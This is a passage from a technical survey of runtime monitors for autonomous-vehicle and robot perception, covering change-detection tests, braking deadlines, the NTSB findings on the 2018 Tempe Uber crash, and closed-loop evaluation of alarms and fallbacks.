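- keep the chance of a false alarm in any window of a given length below a limit

A monitor's miss rate can be high even when its average delay looks acceptable. The yes-or-no monitor took 5.7 frames on average under independence, but it misses 51% of violations if the alarm must come within five frames. A finite moving average adds up the log-likelihood ratios of only the most recent frames. With a five-frame window and a threshold that four alarm frames out of five can reach, it misses 26% and raises a false alarm about every 700 hours. CUSUM with the same threshold would catch the same violations in time but raise slightly more false alarms, because it also counts older evidence.

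The average run length can mislead too. A test that raises an alarm in its first frame half the time, and otherwise after 2,000 hours, has an average run length of 1,000 hours. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, therefore limit the chance of a false alarm in the next *m* frames, given that none has occurred so far. If this chance never exceeds α, the average run length is at least 1 + *m*(1 − α) ÷ α. A limit of 1% for a 100-frame junction crossing guarantees an average of at least 9,901 frames, or 16.5 minutes. But no average run length, however long, guarantees a low chance of a false alarm during a particular crossing.

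*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) derives a rule for raising an alarm within a window when there may be several violations of unknown length. The rule maximizes the chance of catching a randomly encountered violation, given that the test has not yet raised an alarm. If only the violation's first frame counts, the best rule is a threshold on that frame alone. For longer windows, the rule combines the evidence for every possible starting point in the window, and its threshold depends on the recent scores.

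A simpler rule with a fixed threshold becomes nearly optimal when the window is much longer than ln(average run length) ÷ information per frame. This ratio is again 5.5 frames for the independent monitor but 210 frames for the persistent one, so a two-second violation is long compared with the first and very short compared with the second. Tajer and Heydari assume independent frames and known distributions, and note that dependent data would require changes to their analysis.

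### E-detectors

An e-detector guarantees an average run length without a full model of normal driving. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, explain it through gambling. In every frame, a gambler receives one new unit of money and bets everything on the claim that a violation has begun. The bet multiplies the money by a factor *L*, which depends on the frame's score:

- new wealth = *L* × (old wealth + 1)

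The test tracks evidence as a gambler's wealth. At each frame, it adds 1 to the old wealth and multiplies the sum by a factor, which must average at most 1 in normal operation, whatever happened in earlier frames. The gambler then can't expect to profit, so the expected wealth when betting stops is at most the expected number of frames. If the test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, the average run length in normal operation is therefore at least 1/α frames. A CUSUM version replaces "old wealth + 1" with the larger of the old wealth and 1.

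The proof doesn't require independent frames, but the condition on *L* can still fail when alarms persist. In the yes-or-no example, *L* is 80 for an alarm frame and 0.2 for a silent one, so its average is 1 if the chance of an alarm frame is always 1%. But right after a false-alarm frame, that chance is 90%, which raises the average to 72, so the guarantee no longer holds.

A valid bet needs upper limits on both how often false alarms occur and how often they persist. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) includes a detector for changes in the transition probabilities of a two-state Markov chain, the model that earlier sections use for errors and alarms.

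A stricter version limits the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm. The gambler must receive less new money over time, and at most one unit in total. Shin and colleagues point out that this makes the detection delay grow with the logarithm of the time before the violation begins.

### Conformal martingales

A conformal test martingale also works by betting, but it needs no probabilities for the scores. It converts each new score's rank among earlier scores into a p-value, roughly the share of scores at least as high. If the order of the frames carries no information, all p-values are equally likely. The gambler starts with one unit and bets that the p-values will be small. A typical bet multiplies the wealth by 0.5 ÷ √*p*, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1.

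By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A threshold of 20 gives at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, however long the test runs. If the monitor restarts the bet for each trip, the 5% limit applies to each trip separately, so there could be a false alarm every 20 trips on average.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged. Video frames don't satisfy this because shuffling them would break up runs of similar scores.

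*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the assumption fails. It studied systems that forecast the next 96 values of a time series, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. In simulations where nothing changed, a martingale with a 5% false alarm limit raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had independent random errors, but in 58 or 59 of 60 when the errors overlapped as they do in practice. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee, as long as the scoring method stayed fixed. Perception monitors that read overlapping windows of scans have the same problem on a smaller scale.

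A more practical weakness is that the gambler loses money during normal driving. With the bet above, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.19 per frame. After an hour of normal driving, a violation with a p-value of 0.01 in every frame would have to last more than 4,300 frames, or seven minutes, to make up the losses and set off the alarm.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the original method's detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their method starts a new bet in every frame, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. In their simulations, it detected changes up to about 350 times faster. It also limits early false alarms when set to guarantee an average run length instead. If that average is 1,000 hours, the chance of a false alarm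 in the first 20 minutes is at most 1 in 3,000. These results assume that the observations are independent.

The guarantees compare as follows:

| Test | Guarantee if nothing is ever wrong | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with likelihoods | minimum average run length | correct probabilities, including any dependence |
| E-detector | minimum average run length | betting factor averages at most 1, given the past |
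| E-detector with a limited total stake | maximum chance of any false alarm, ever | same as above |
| Conformal martingale | maximum chance of any false alarm, ever | exchangeable frames |
| Threshold from whole trips | maximum chance of any false alarm in one new trip | new trip is exchangeable with the recorded ones |

Small changes to a method can also remove its false-alarm guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares every new score with the same fixed calibration set, as a car's monitor might, so it treats its false-alarm limit as nominal and checks it only by experiment.

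### Emergency braking in simulated rain

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) was among the first papers to combine conformal martingales and CUSUM in a perception monitor. A simulated car used a camera to estimate its distance from a stopped vehicle, and the monitor had to detect when the rain became heavier than in the training images.

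They found that a martingale computed over successive frames would keep growing even in familiar weather, because the frames are correlated. One of their monitors avoids this by generating several random reconstructions of each image and computing a separate martingale for every frame. CUSUM then adds up the logarithms of these martingales over time. The conformal reasoning applies only to the reconstructions within a frame. It doesn't cover the CUSUM total, so they chose its threshold by search.

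With ten reconstructions per image, one setting raised no false alarms in 108 normal runs and detected the heavy rain in all 92 other runs. The average delay was 18.65 frames, or 0.93 seconds at 20 frames per second. If the normal runs lasted about seven seconds, like the one that Cai and Koutsoukos show in detail, they total less than 13 minutes. Zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a rate of up to 14 an hour, at 95% confidence.

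### Hazard alarms on an off-road robot

*CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) uses longer recordings from a wheeled robot driven over rough ground. Its monitor checks whether the robot's path is becoming dangerous, not whether perception is correct, but it faces the same trade-off. Twice a second, a neural network scores the risk that a person would judge the drive unsafe within the next four seconds. CUSUM adds up the scores that are more than three standard deviations above normal.

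The test data contained 142 hazards at five new sites. A hazard began when, according to three annotators, continuing would lead into danger, and ended when a person took control. Kang and Seo aimed for ten false alarms an hour and compared several rules on the same risk score:

| Rule | Hazards detected | False alarms per hour, lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 85 of 142 | 7.3 to 12.9 |
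| Threshold on a single frame | 53 | 0 to 17.8 |
| Exponentially weighted average | 37 | 5.7 to 15.9 |
| Sum over the last eight frames | 26 | 5.7 to 14.7 |
| Conformal martingale | 16 | 2.4 to 19.6 |

CUSUM did best because the score tended to rise weakly but persistently as the robot approached a hazard, while about 97% of normal frames added nothing to the total. The comparison may favour CUSUM somewhat, because Kang and Seo weighted the training examples in a way that raised the highest scores, the only ones CUSUM counts at this setting. With equal weights, CUSUM detected only 45 hazards.

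The median delay for detected hazards was 3.72 seconds. If the 57 missed hazards count as infinite delays, the median is at least 6.5 seconds. The monitor detected only 22% of all hazards within three seconds, but 64 of the 85 alarms came more than two seconds before the person took over.

Kang and Seo do not claim CUSUM's theoretical guarantees. They set each site's threshold from its first two minutes of normal driving, and the rates in the table come from all 205 minutes. Two minutes is very little data for setting a threshold, because at ten false alarms an hour, 72% of two-minute recordings would contain none, and a single one would correspond to a rate of 30 an hour. The overall rate of about nine an hour was close to the target, but it is based on only 32 false alarms, and the site with the highest rate had just two.

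## Detection delay and the time left to react

A detection delay of one second may be harmless or fatal, depending on the vehicle's speed and the range of its sensors. These factors and the brakes determine the deadline, the latest moment at which an alarm still leaves time for a safe response.

### Calculating the deadline

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a pedestrian comes into view 60 metres ahead. The detector misses the pedestrian from the first frame, so only an alarm will make the car brake. The car can decelerate at 6 metres per second squared, and its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond.

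1. Braking to a stop takes 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres.
2. The car covers another 20 × 0.3 = 6 metres while the brakes respond.
3. That leaves 60 − 33.3 − 6 = 20.7 metres, which the car covers in about 1 second.

The monitor and its filter therefore have about 10 frames between them. In general:

- time for monitor and filter = sight distance ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration) − brake response time

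*Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) applies the same kind of budget to obstacle detectors. The budget must cover both the time the computer needs for each image and the time until a detector first finds the obstacle with enough confidence. Two detectors that run equally fast can therefore leave very different amounts of time for braking.

The time left to react depends on the road surface as well as the software. If rain reduces the car's deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the braking distance grows to 50 metres and the monitor has 2 frames instead of 10. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives a stopping distance of 25.84 metres at 48 km/h on dry asphalt for a driver with a one-second reaction time. The car covers just over half of that distance before the driver begins to brake.

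The deadline is a fixed point on the road, 39.3 metres before the pedestrian. If the detector loses the pedestrian from 45 metres away, before the car has started to brake, only 2 frames remain before the car reaches that point.

### Time limits in cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic faults, has a similar limit called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A safety manual from the chip maker Texas Instruments requires the controller to detect a fault and reach a safe state within this interval. A neural network can overlook a pedestrian without any fault in the electronics, but the time limit works the same way.

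The time a monitor has to react depends on what engineers count as the hazardous event. In the example, the collision comes after 3 seconds if nobody brakes, but braking must begin after 1.33 seconds to prevent it. A monitor allowed 3 seconds could meet that limit and still raise every alarm too late. Jones and colleagues note that engineers currently judge the start of the hazardous event subjectively, and propose a collision-hazard score from 0 to 100. Engineers would introduce a fault, measure the time until the score passes a chosen threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard.

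In aviation, the limit on detection delay is called the time to alert. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) lists values from five minutes for the least demanding en-route navigation to six seconds for the most demanding landing approaches. An SBAS, or satellite-based augmentation system, is a network of ground stations that checks navigation satellites and broadcasts corrections and warnings.

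The aviation rule for dangerous errors counts episodes. For the most demanding approaches, the chance that a position error exceeds its stated bound for more than 5.2 consecutive seconds must be below 2 in 10 million per approach. An error that lasts 5 seconds doesn't count, however many samples it affects. The full limit is six seconds, and the remaining 0.8 seconds are for the cockpit display.

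False alerts have a separate limit, which a study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, assumes to be 4 per million 15-second intervals. The study also assumes a limit of 1 in 10 million per approach on the risk of a dangerous undetected error. Over a 150-second approach, the permitted risk of a false alert is therefore about 400 times that of a dangerous undetected error.

Engineers can also gain time without making the monitor more sensitive. Renazé, Bourga and colleagues examine a European system in *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*. In that system, an alert may wait up to a second for the next measurement and another second for the next broadcast, which itself takes a second. They estimate that more frequent measurements and faster processing and data links could cut the total from six seconds to four, and that a new type of short alert message could bring it close to 2.5.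 In the car example, brakes that responded in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.3 would give the monitor two more frames.

### Counting late alarms as misses

An alarm after the deadline can't prevent the collision, so the evaluator should count it as a miss:

- share alarmed in time = episodes with an alarm by the deadline ÷ all episodes that begin before their deadline

Detection delay must be measured to the alarm that reaches the vehicle, after any filtering. Episodes that begin too late for any response belong in a separate count, because the vehicle may still crash even though no monitor could help.

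*Dual Stress* (2026), which tests monitors for a navigation controller, counts an alarm only if it comes at least 0.1 seconds before a deadline. The deadline is the last time step before the deceleration needed to avoid contact exceeds the maximum the brakes can provide. In two of its examples, both of the monitors under comparison raise an alarm before the collision, but only one does so before the deadline. A rule that accepted any alarm before the collision would score them equally. A stricter test then checks whether braking at the alarm prevents the collision.

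The average delay doesn't show how many violations get an alarm in time. In the running example with a ten-frame filter, the average delay is 17 frames, well past a ten-frame deadline, but 71% of violations still get an alarm before the deadline.

### What waiting costs

The table applies a ten-frame deadline to the running example. The filter requires *k* consecutive alarm frames, and there are two violations an hour.

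| *k* | False-alarm episodes per hour | Violations alarmed in time | Violations alarmed before they end (20 frames) | Late or missed violations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 3.6 | 87% | 92% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 81% | 88% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 71% | 80% | 0.57 |

Raising *k* from 1 to 5 avoids about nine false alarms for every additional late or missed violation, but raising it from 5 to 10 avoids only about five. If a late alarm is as bad as seven false alarms, five frames is the best of the three settings. If it is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the developer should not use this filter at all. A filter that requires 11 frames cannot meet the deadline, although it would still catch most violations before they end.

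These figures assume that the monitor misses frames at the same rate throughout the violation. If it misses more frames while the pedestrian is far away, the share of violations that trigger an alarm in time will be lower, because all ten frames before the deadline come from that part of the approach.

### Speed and sight distance

With the same brakes, the number of frames available to the monitor and filter changes rapidly:

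| Speed | Hazard visible at 40 m | At 60 m | At 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 28 | 48 | 68 |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 11 | 24 | 37 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Where the table shows 0, even a perfect monitor is too late, so the car must drive more slowly or see further.

Suppose a developer wants the fewest false alarms while still raising an alarm in time for at least 80% of violations. At 20 metres per second with 60 metres of visibility, the longest suitable filter is 5 frames, which gives 2.4 false alarms an hour. With 80 metres of visibility, the filter can be 10 frames long, and false alarms fall to 1.4 an hour. At 25 metres per second with 80 metres of visibility, the limit is 4 frames, with 2.6 false alarms an hour. A fixed-length filter must be short enough for the shortest deadline the car will face, but one that adapts to speed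 and visibility can use more frames when there is time.

At 10 metres per second, a two-second violation that begins when the pedestrian comes into view at 60 metres ends long before the deadline. The detector may then find the pedestrian in time without any alarm, but the planner must still react promptly, which the controller in Ganiuly and colleagues' simulations did not always do.

### The Tempe crash

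On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, had been travelling at about 71 km/h, close to the speed in the example above. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded:

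| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no predicted path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
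| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path; the system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | the operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which together would have shown that she was crossing the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

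By design, the system then suppressed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert when the wait began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The rule worked like a persistence filter on the system's emergency detection.

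By then, 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds had passed, and the suppression took up 1 of the remaining 1.2 seconds. The recorded speeds put the SUV about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared, which was above the system's limit of 7 but slightly below the 9 that police found the SUV could achieve on that road. Even at 9, a delay of about a tenth of a second would have made it impossible to stop in time.

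Removing the wait alone would not have helped much. The system also capped the rate at which braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. If it had started braking at once under that limit, the SUV would have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h instead of 63. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. These rough estimates ignore any delay in the brakes. In any case, the system was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

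The operator looked down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash.

The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber's group contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and doing too little to address their complacency, all because of an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

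The board found that action suppression removed layers of protection, particularly when combined with the decision not to brake to make a crash less severe. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still in development, and it did not name action suppression in its statement of probable cause.

Uber later shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. It also made the system keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 40 km/h at the time, so this doesn't show how often false alarms would occur at the speed of the Tempe crash.

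### Graded responses

A vehicle can slow gently at the first alarm frame and brake hard only once the alarm has persisted. Aviation also grades its alerts by urgency. The US Department of Transportation's *Considerations for Alerting* (2013) distinguishes warnings, which require an immediate response from the crew; cautions, which require a later response; and advisories, which may require one.

The Volvo's factory-fitted safety system gave a warning and then braked automatically, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the safety system's response in the Tempe crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact and braking 1.4 seconds before. Even with no driver response, the SUV avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. In the 17 without a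 collision, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so a response that comes too late to stop the car may still prevent a collision. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise.

If the car with 60 metres of visibility brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the first alarm frame, it can wait for up to 16 consecutive alarm frames before braking hard, instead of 10. This assumes that the alarm starts in the first frame and persists. False alarms would then cause hard braking 0.7 times an hour instead of 1.4, although the car would still slow gently 3.6 times an hour.

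With a ten-frame filter for hard braking, gentle braking raises the share of violations that the car handles in time only from 71% to about 74%. This is because the remaining failures come mostly from long runs of missed frames, during which the car doesn't slow at all.

Slowing down before any alarm avoids this problem. If the car approaches at 18 metres per second instead of 20, the monitor and filter have 15 frames instead of 10. This helps even when the monitor misses the first few frames, but it slows every journey through such places.

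Slowing gently for a false alarm is also a problem if the alarm lasts, because the lost speed adds up, as it would have with the 19-second phantom that Kaul and colleagues describe. The car therefore needs a limit on how much speed it may lose to an unconfirmed alarm before the alarm is confirmed or dismissed.

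## Counting when an alarm changes what happens next

Most of the rates so far come from recordings, in which the vehicle takes the same path whatever the monitor does. In closed-loop operation, an alarm triggers a fallback, which affects how long the violation lasts, what the sensors detect next and whether anyone gets hurt. The same monitor can therefore produce very different counts on the same road.

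### What the fallback hides

If a car brakes for an alarm and no collision follows, the log looks the same whether the alarm prevented a collision or there was never any danger.

The fallback can also cut violations short. Suppose that every alarm in the running example hands control to a human driver and that the log of perception errors ends there. Violations that would have lasted 20 frames would average 3.5 frames in the log, because the monitor usually raises an alarm in the first frame. Nearly all the violations logged at full length would be ones the monitor missed. A developer who didn't account for this could conclude that perception errors are too brief to matter.

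Statisticians call such durations censored, because the log records only their minimum length. The usual corrections assume that the cut-off is unrelated to how much longer the violation would have lasted. That assumption is doubtful here, since a monitor may react sooner to severe errors than to mild ones.

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same trials with and without a fallback that stopped a robot arm and locked its joints. Their monitor checks whether a learned safety condition still fits the way the arm moves, so it tests an assumption about motion rather than perception. They introduced a fault in each of 180 runs, for example by rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing the arm with a constant force.

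| | Alarm ignored | Arm stops at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an alarm | 137 | 137 |
| Runs in which the arm left its safe area | 83 | 19 |
| Tasks completed | 12 | 10 |

The number of runs with an alarm is the same with or without stops because a stop can affect only what happens after the first alarm. If the paired runs were identical up to that point, the stops prevented 64 unsafe exits. At least 54 other stops halted an arm that would have stayed in its safe area, although few of those arms would have completed their task. The runs with stops could not have shown this by themselves.

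### Alarms from a stopped vehicle

A moving car soon passes most things that cause false alarms, as with the phantom roadside vehicle that Motro and Ghosh describe. If the car had stopped for the phantom, its view would have stayed the same and the false detection might have continued.

Suppose each false alarm in the running example stops the car and lasts until a remote operator releases the car a minute later. False alarms begin 3.6 times per hour of driving.

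| Response to the alarm | False-alarm episodes per hour | Share of frames in false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0.1% |
| Car stays stopped until the operator releases it | 3.4 | 6% |
| Car clears the alarm every 10 seconds, but it returns each time | 20 | 6% |

The second row has slightly fewer episodes than the first because the car spends part of each hour standing still. A latch would give the same result even if the monitor's own alarm flickered during the stop.

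Once released, the car may need a cool-down, a period in which it ignores new alarms so it can drive past the object. A 30-second cool-down would leave it unprotected for about 100 seconds an hour. At two violations an hour, up to 0.06 an hour would begin during cool-downs, in addition to the 0.15 the monitor already misses.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how a cool-down affects the count. A simulated household robot plans about five seconds of movement at a time, and a monitor compares the camera images with the expected results of those movements. After an alarm, the robot replaces the rest of its plan and then ignores further alarms for a set time, the cool-down.

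In 1,080 attempts at household tasks, Liu and colleagues disturbed the robot, for example by moving an object. The monitor's score crossed the alarm threshold in every attempt, but the robot replaced its plan in only 86.2% of them. In the others, the crossings fell within a cool-down or came too late in the plan to change it.

The robot's responses also clustered. In 1,500 undisturbed attempts, it replaced its plan at least once in 4.8% and at least twice in 0.7%. About 15% of the attempts with one replacement had another. Some attempts may have been harder, or the first replacement may have led to the second. Liu and colleagues' false-alarm guarantee covers only the first unnecessary intervention, because they calibrated the threshold on attempts without any.

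Fallbacks can also affect other vehicles. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion. An average number of requests per car would not have predicted this, because a single cause affected many cars at once. Waymo paused its service and later began giving the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

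### Replaying, running silently and branching

Developers have three main ways to count alarms, which differ in what happens after the first one:

| Method | What happens after an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying a recording | the recording continues unchanged | never shows the scenes that a fallback would create |
| Running the monitor silently | the vehicle carries on, and the log records the alarm | a human driver may intervene and hide the outcome |
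| Branching a simulation | the simulator restarts from the alarm, with and without the fallback | the simulated world may react unrealistically |

Replay lets developers compare many monitors on identical data. Silent running adds live sensors and real processing delays. Both work well for measuring how often first alarms occur, but any later alarm occurs in a drive where the vehicle did not respond to the first.

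Liu and colleagues used all three methods, measuring false alarms in silent runs, comparing detectors by replaying the same runs, and comparing repairs by branching from the first alarm. With later alarms disabled, the best repair rule rescued 16.9% of the disturbed attempts that would have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. Without the monitor, 28.6% of disturbed attempts succeeded, so a single repair would raise this to about 40%. With later alarms enabled, 47.6% succeeded, so a count that ended at the first alarm would have missed much of the benefit.

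Branching is harder on the road, where other people react to the vehicle. When a safety driver takes over from an automated car, nobody sees what the car would have done. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated the seconds after each takeover during 6.1 million miles. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so counting every takeover as a prevented collision would have overstated the number prevented more than a thousandfold. Across those miles and another 65,000 driverless miles, there were 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones, so counting only real contacts would have left out most of the total.

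Schwall and colleagues also explain that replaying other drivers' recorded movements can produce a false collision. Suppose an automated car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. In a simulation without the takeover, the automated car keeps slowing, but the recorded car behind does not, so the two overlap. A real driver would probably have braked. In such cases, the researchers replace the recording with a model of how people brake and swerve. The model gives one response per situation, although real drivers vary, and Schwall and colleagues call the results informative but not definitive.

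California no longer relies on takeover counts. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. During testing, companies must now report takeovers that respond to a system failure. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled among the new reporting requirements. Hard braking per mile roughly measures the interruptions passengers experience, but it does not show which events prevented harm.

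### Scoring what the vehicle does

The simple versions of Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost given earlier count frames. In their general form, Guerin and colleagues define them by what happens to the vehicle afterwards, averaged over many situations:

- Safety Gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual Hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
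- Availability Cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it

The first two add up to the hazard that perception would cause without a monitor.

Guerin and colleagues compared both forms in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked if its detector found the pedestrian in a critical area ahead. The monitor raised an alarm if image contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. An alarm stopped the car instantly and ended the episode. The test had 53 runs of 220 frames with simulated smoke, sun flare and other image faults.

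| | Counting frames | Counting what happened to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual Hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability Cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

At the frame level, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and raised false alarms in 6.5% of all frames. In closed loop, it prevented only half of the accidents and eliminated 80% of the car's driving frames, or 176 per run. A single alarm in frame 20 can eliminate up to 200 driving frames.

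The availability figure depends on the rule that the car never restarts. If the car could resume after two seconds, a brief false alarm would reduce availability much less. The safety figures are uncertain because they are based on about eight accidents (15% of 53 runs). Preventing four of eight is compatible with a true prevention rate from 16% to 84%. The safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian, so a needless stop that caused a rear-end crash would not have lowered it.

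A false alarm can reduce safety. In another test, Guerin and colleagues scored a monitor that rejects unsafe emergency landing areas for a drone. When they scored each proposed area separately, the monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195. When they scored where the drone landed, the Safety Gain fell to 0.108 and the Residual Hazard rose to 0.212. If the monitor rejects a safe area and there is no other, the drone must open its parachute wherever it is.

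*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses the same three score names but bases its safety penalty on whether the monitor detected each error, so its results are closer to the frame counts.

### RESCUE: the latest recoverable checkpoint

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, October 2026) used branching on a much larger scale to test whether acting on alarms is worthwhile. It studied two neural networks, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that control a simulated robot arm. The monitors checked for signs that the robot was failing, such as a lack of movement, and did not check perception specifically.

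The data contain 1,562 task attempts, of which 262 failed. The simulator saved its complete state every 8 or 10 steps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted it from 10,083 of these checkpoints, producing 128,340 branches. In some branches the robot simply continued. In others it first followed a fixed recovery script: freeze, release any object it was holding, pull back and try again.

A checkpoint counts as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it is at least 50%. The estimate is deliberately cautious. With four branches, at least three must succeed. The latest recoverable checkpoint is the robot's counterpart to a car's physical deadline, but it depends on the response as well as the situation. These are the results for the main tasks, which include disturbances such as sensor noise:

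| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 66 | 55 |
| With a recoverable checkpoint if the robot continues | 14 | 25 |
| Median latest checkpoint, out of 220 steps | 44 | 90 |
| With a recoverable checkpoint if it uses the script | 33 | 25 |
| Median latest checkpoint, out of 220 steps | 64 | 70 |

The script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures for OpenVLA-OFT but did not increase it for π0.5. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, the script made fewer failures recoverable than simply continuing did. An alarm at step 60 could therefore come in time for one response but too late for another.

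When the robot simply continued, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the latest recoverable checkpoint, counting only failures that had both an alarm and such a checkpoint. This share of late alarms means little without a comparison to alarms raised at random times, which for OpenVLA-OFT would also have been late in about 73% of cases.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it pays to stop the robot at an alarm, reset it and start again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of time so that a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. The break-even rate is the share of otherwise successful attempts in which the monitor can raise a false alarm before stopping costs more than never intervening:

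- break-even rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *d* × *c* × (*T* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *c* × *r* + *C*)

The part before the division by (1 − *c* × *r* + *C*) is the time saved by ending failures early. The expression in those brackets is the cost of a false alarm, which consists of a reset and a new attempt, minus the time left in the interrupted one. The table gives the values for a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has not moved appreciably for some time:

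| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, share of attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| *d*, share of failures with an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| *c*, cost per step | 0.00103 | 0.00089 |
| *T*, length of a failed attempt, in steps | 220 | 220 |
| *t*, average step of the alarm in a failed attempt | 133 | 129 |
| *r*, steps left when a false alarm interrupts a success | 54 | 66 |
| *C*, cost per completed task without a monitor | 0.297 | 0.255 |
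| **Break-even false-alarm rate** | **1.01%** | **0.45%** |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even rate for an ideal detector | 2.78–3.32% | 2.02–2.39% |

Even an ideal detector, which raises an alarm in the first step of every attempt that will fail, saves only 220 steps per failure. That is equivalent to about 0.23 resets for OpenVLA-OFT, while a false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. With about six successes for every failure, false alarms in more than about 3% of the successes would cancel the savings.

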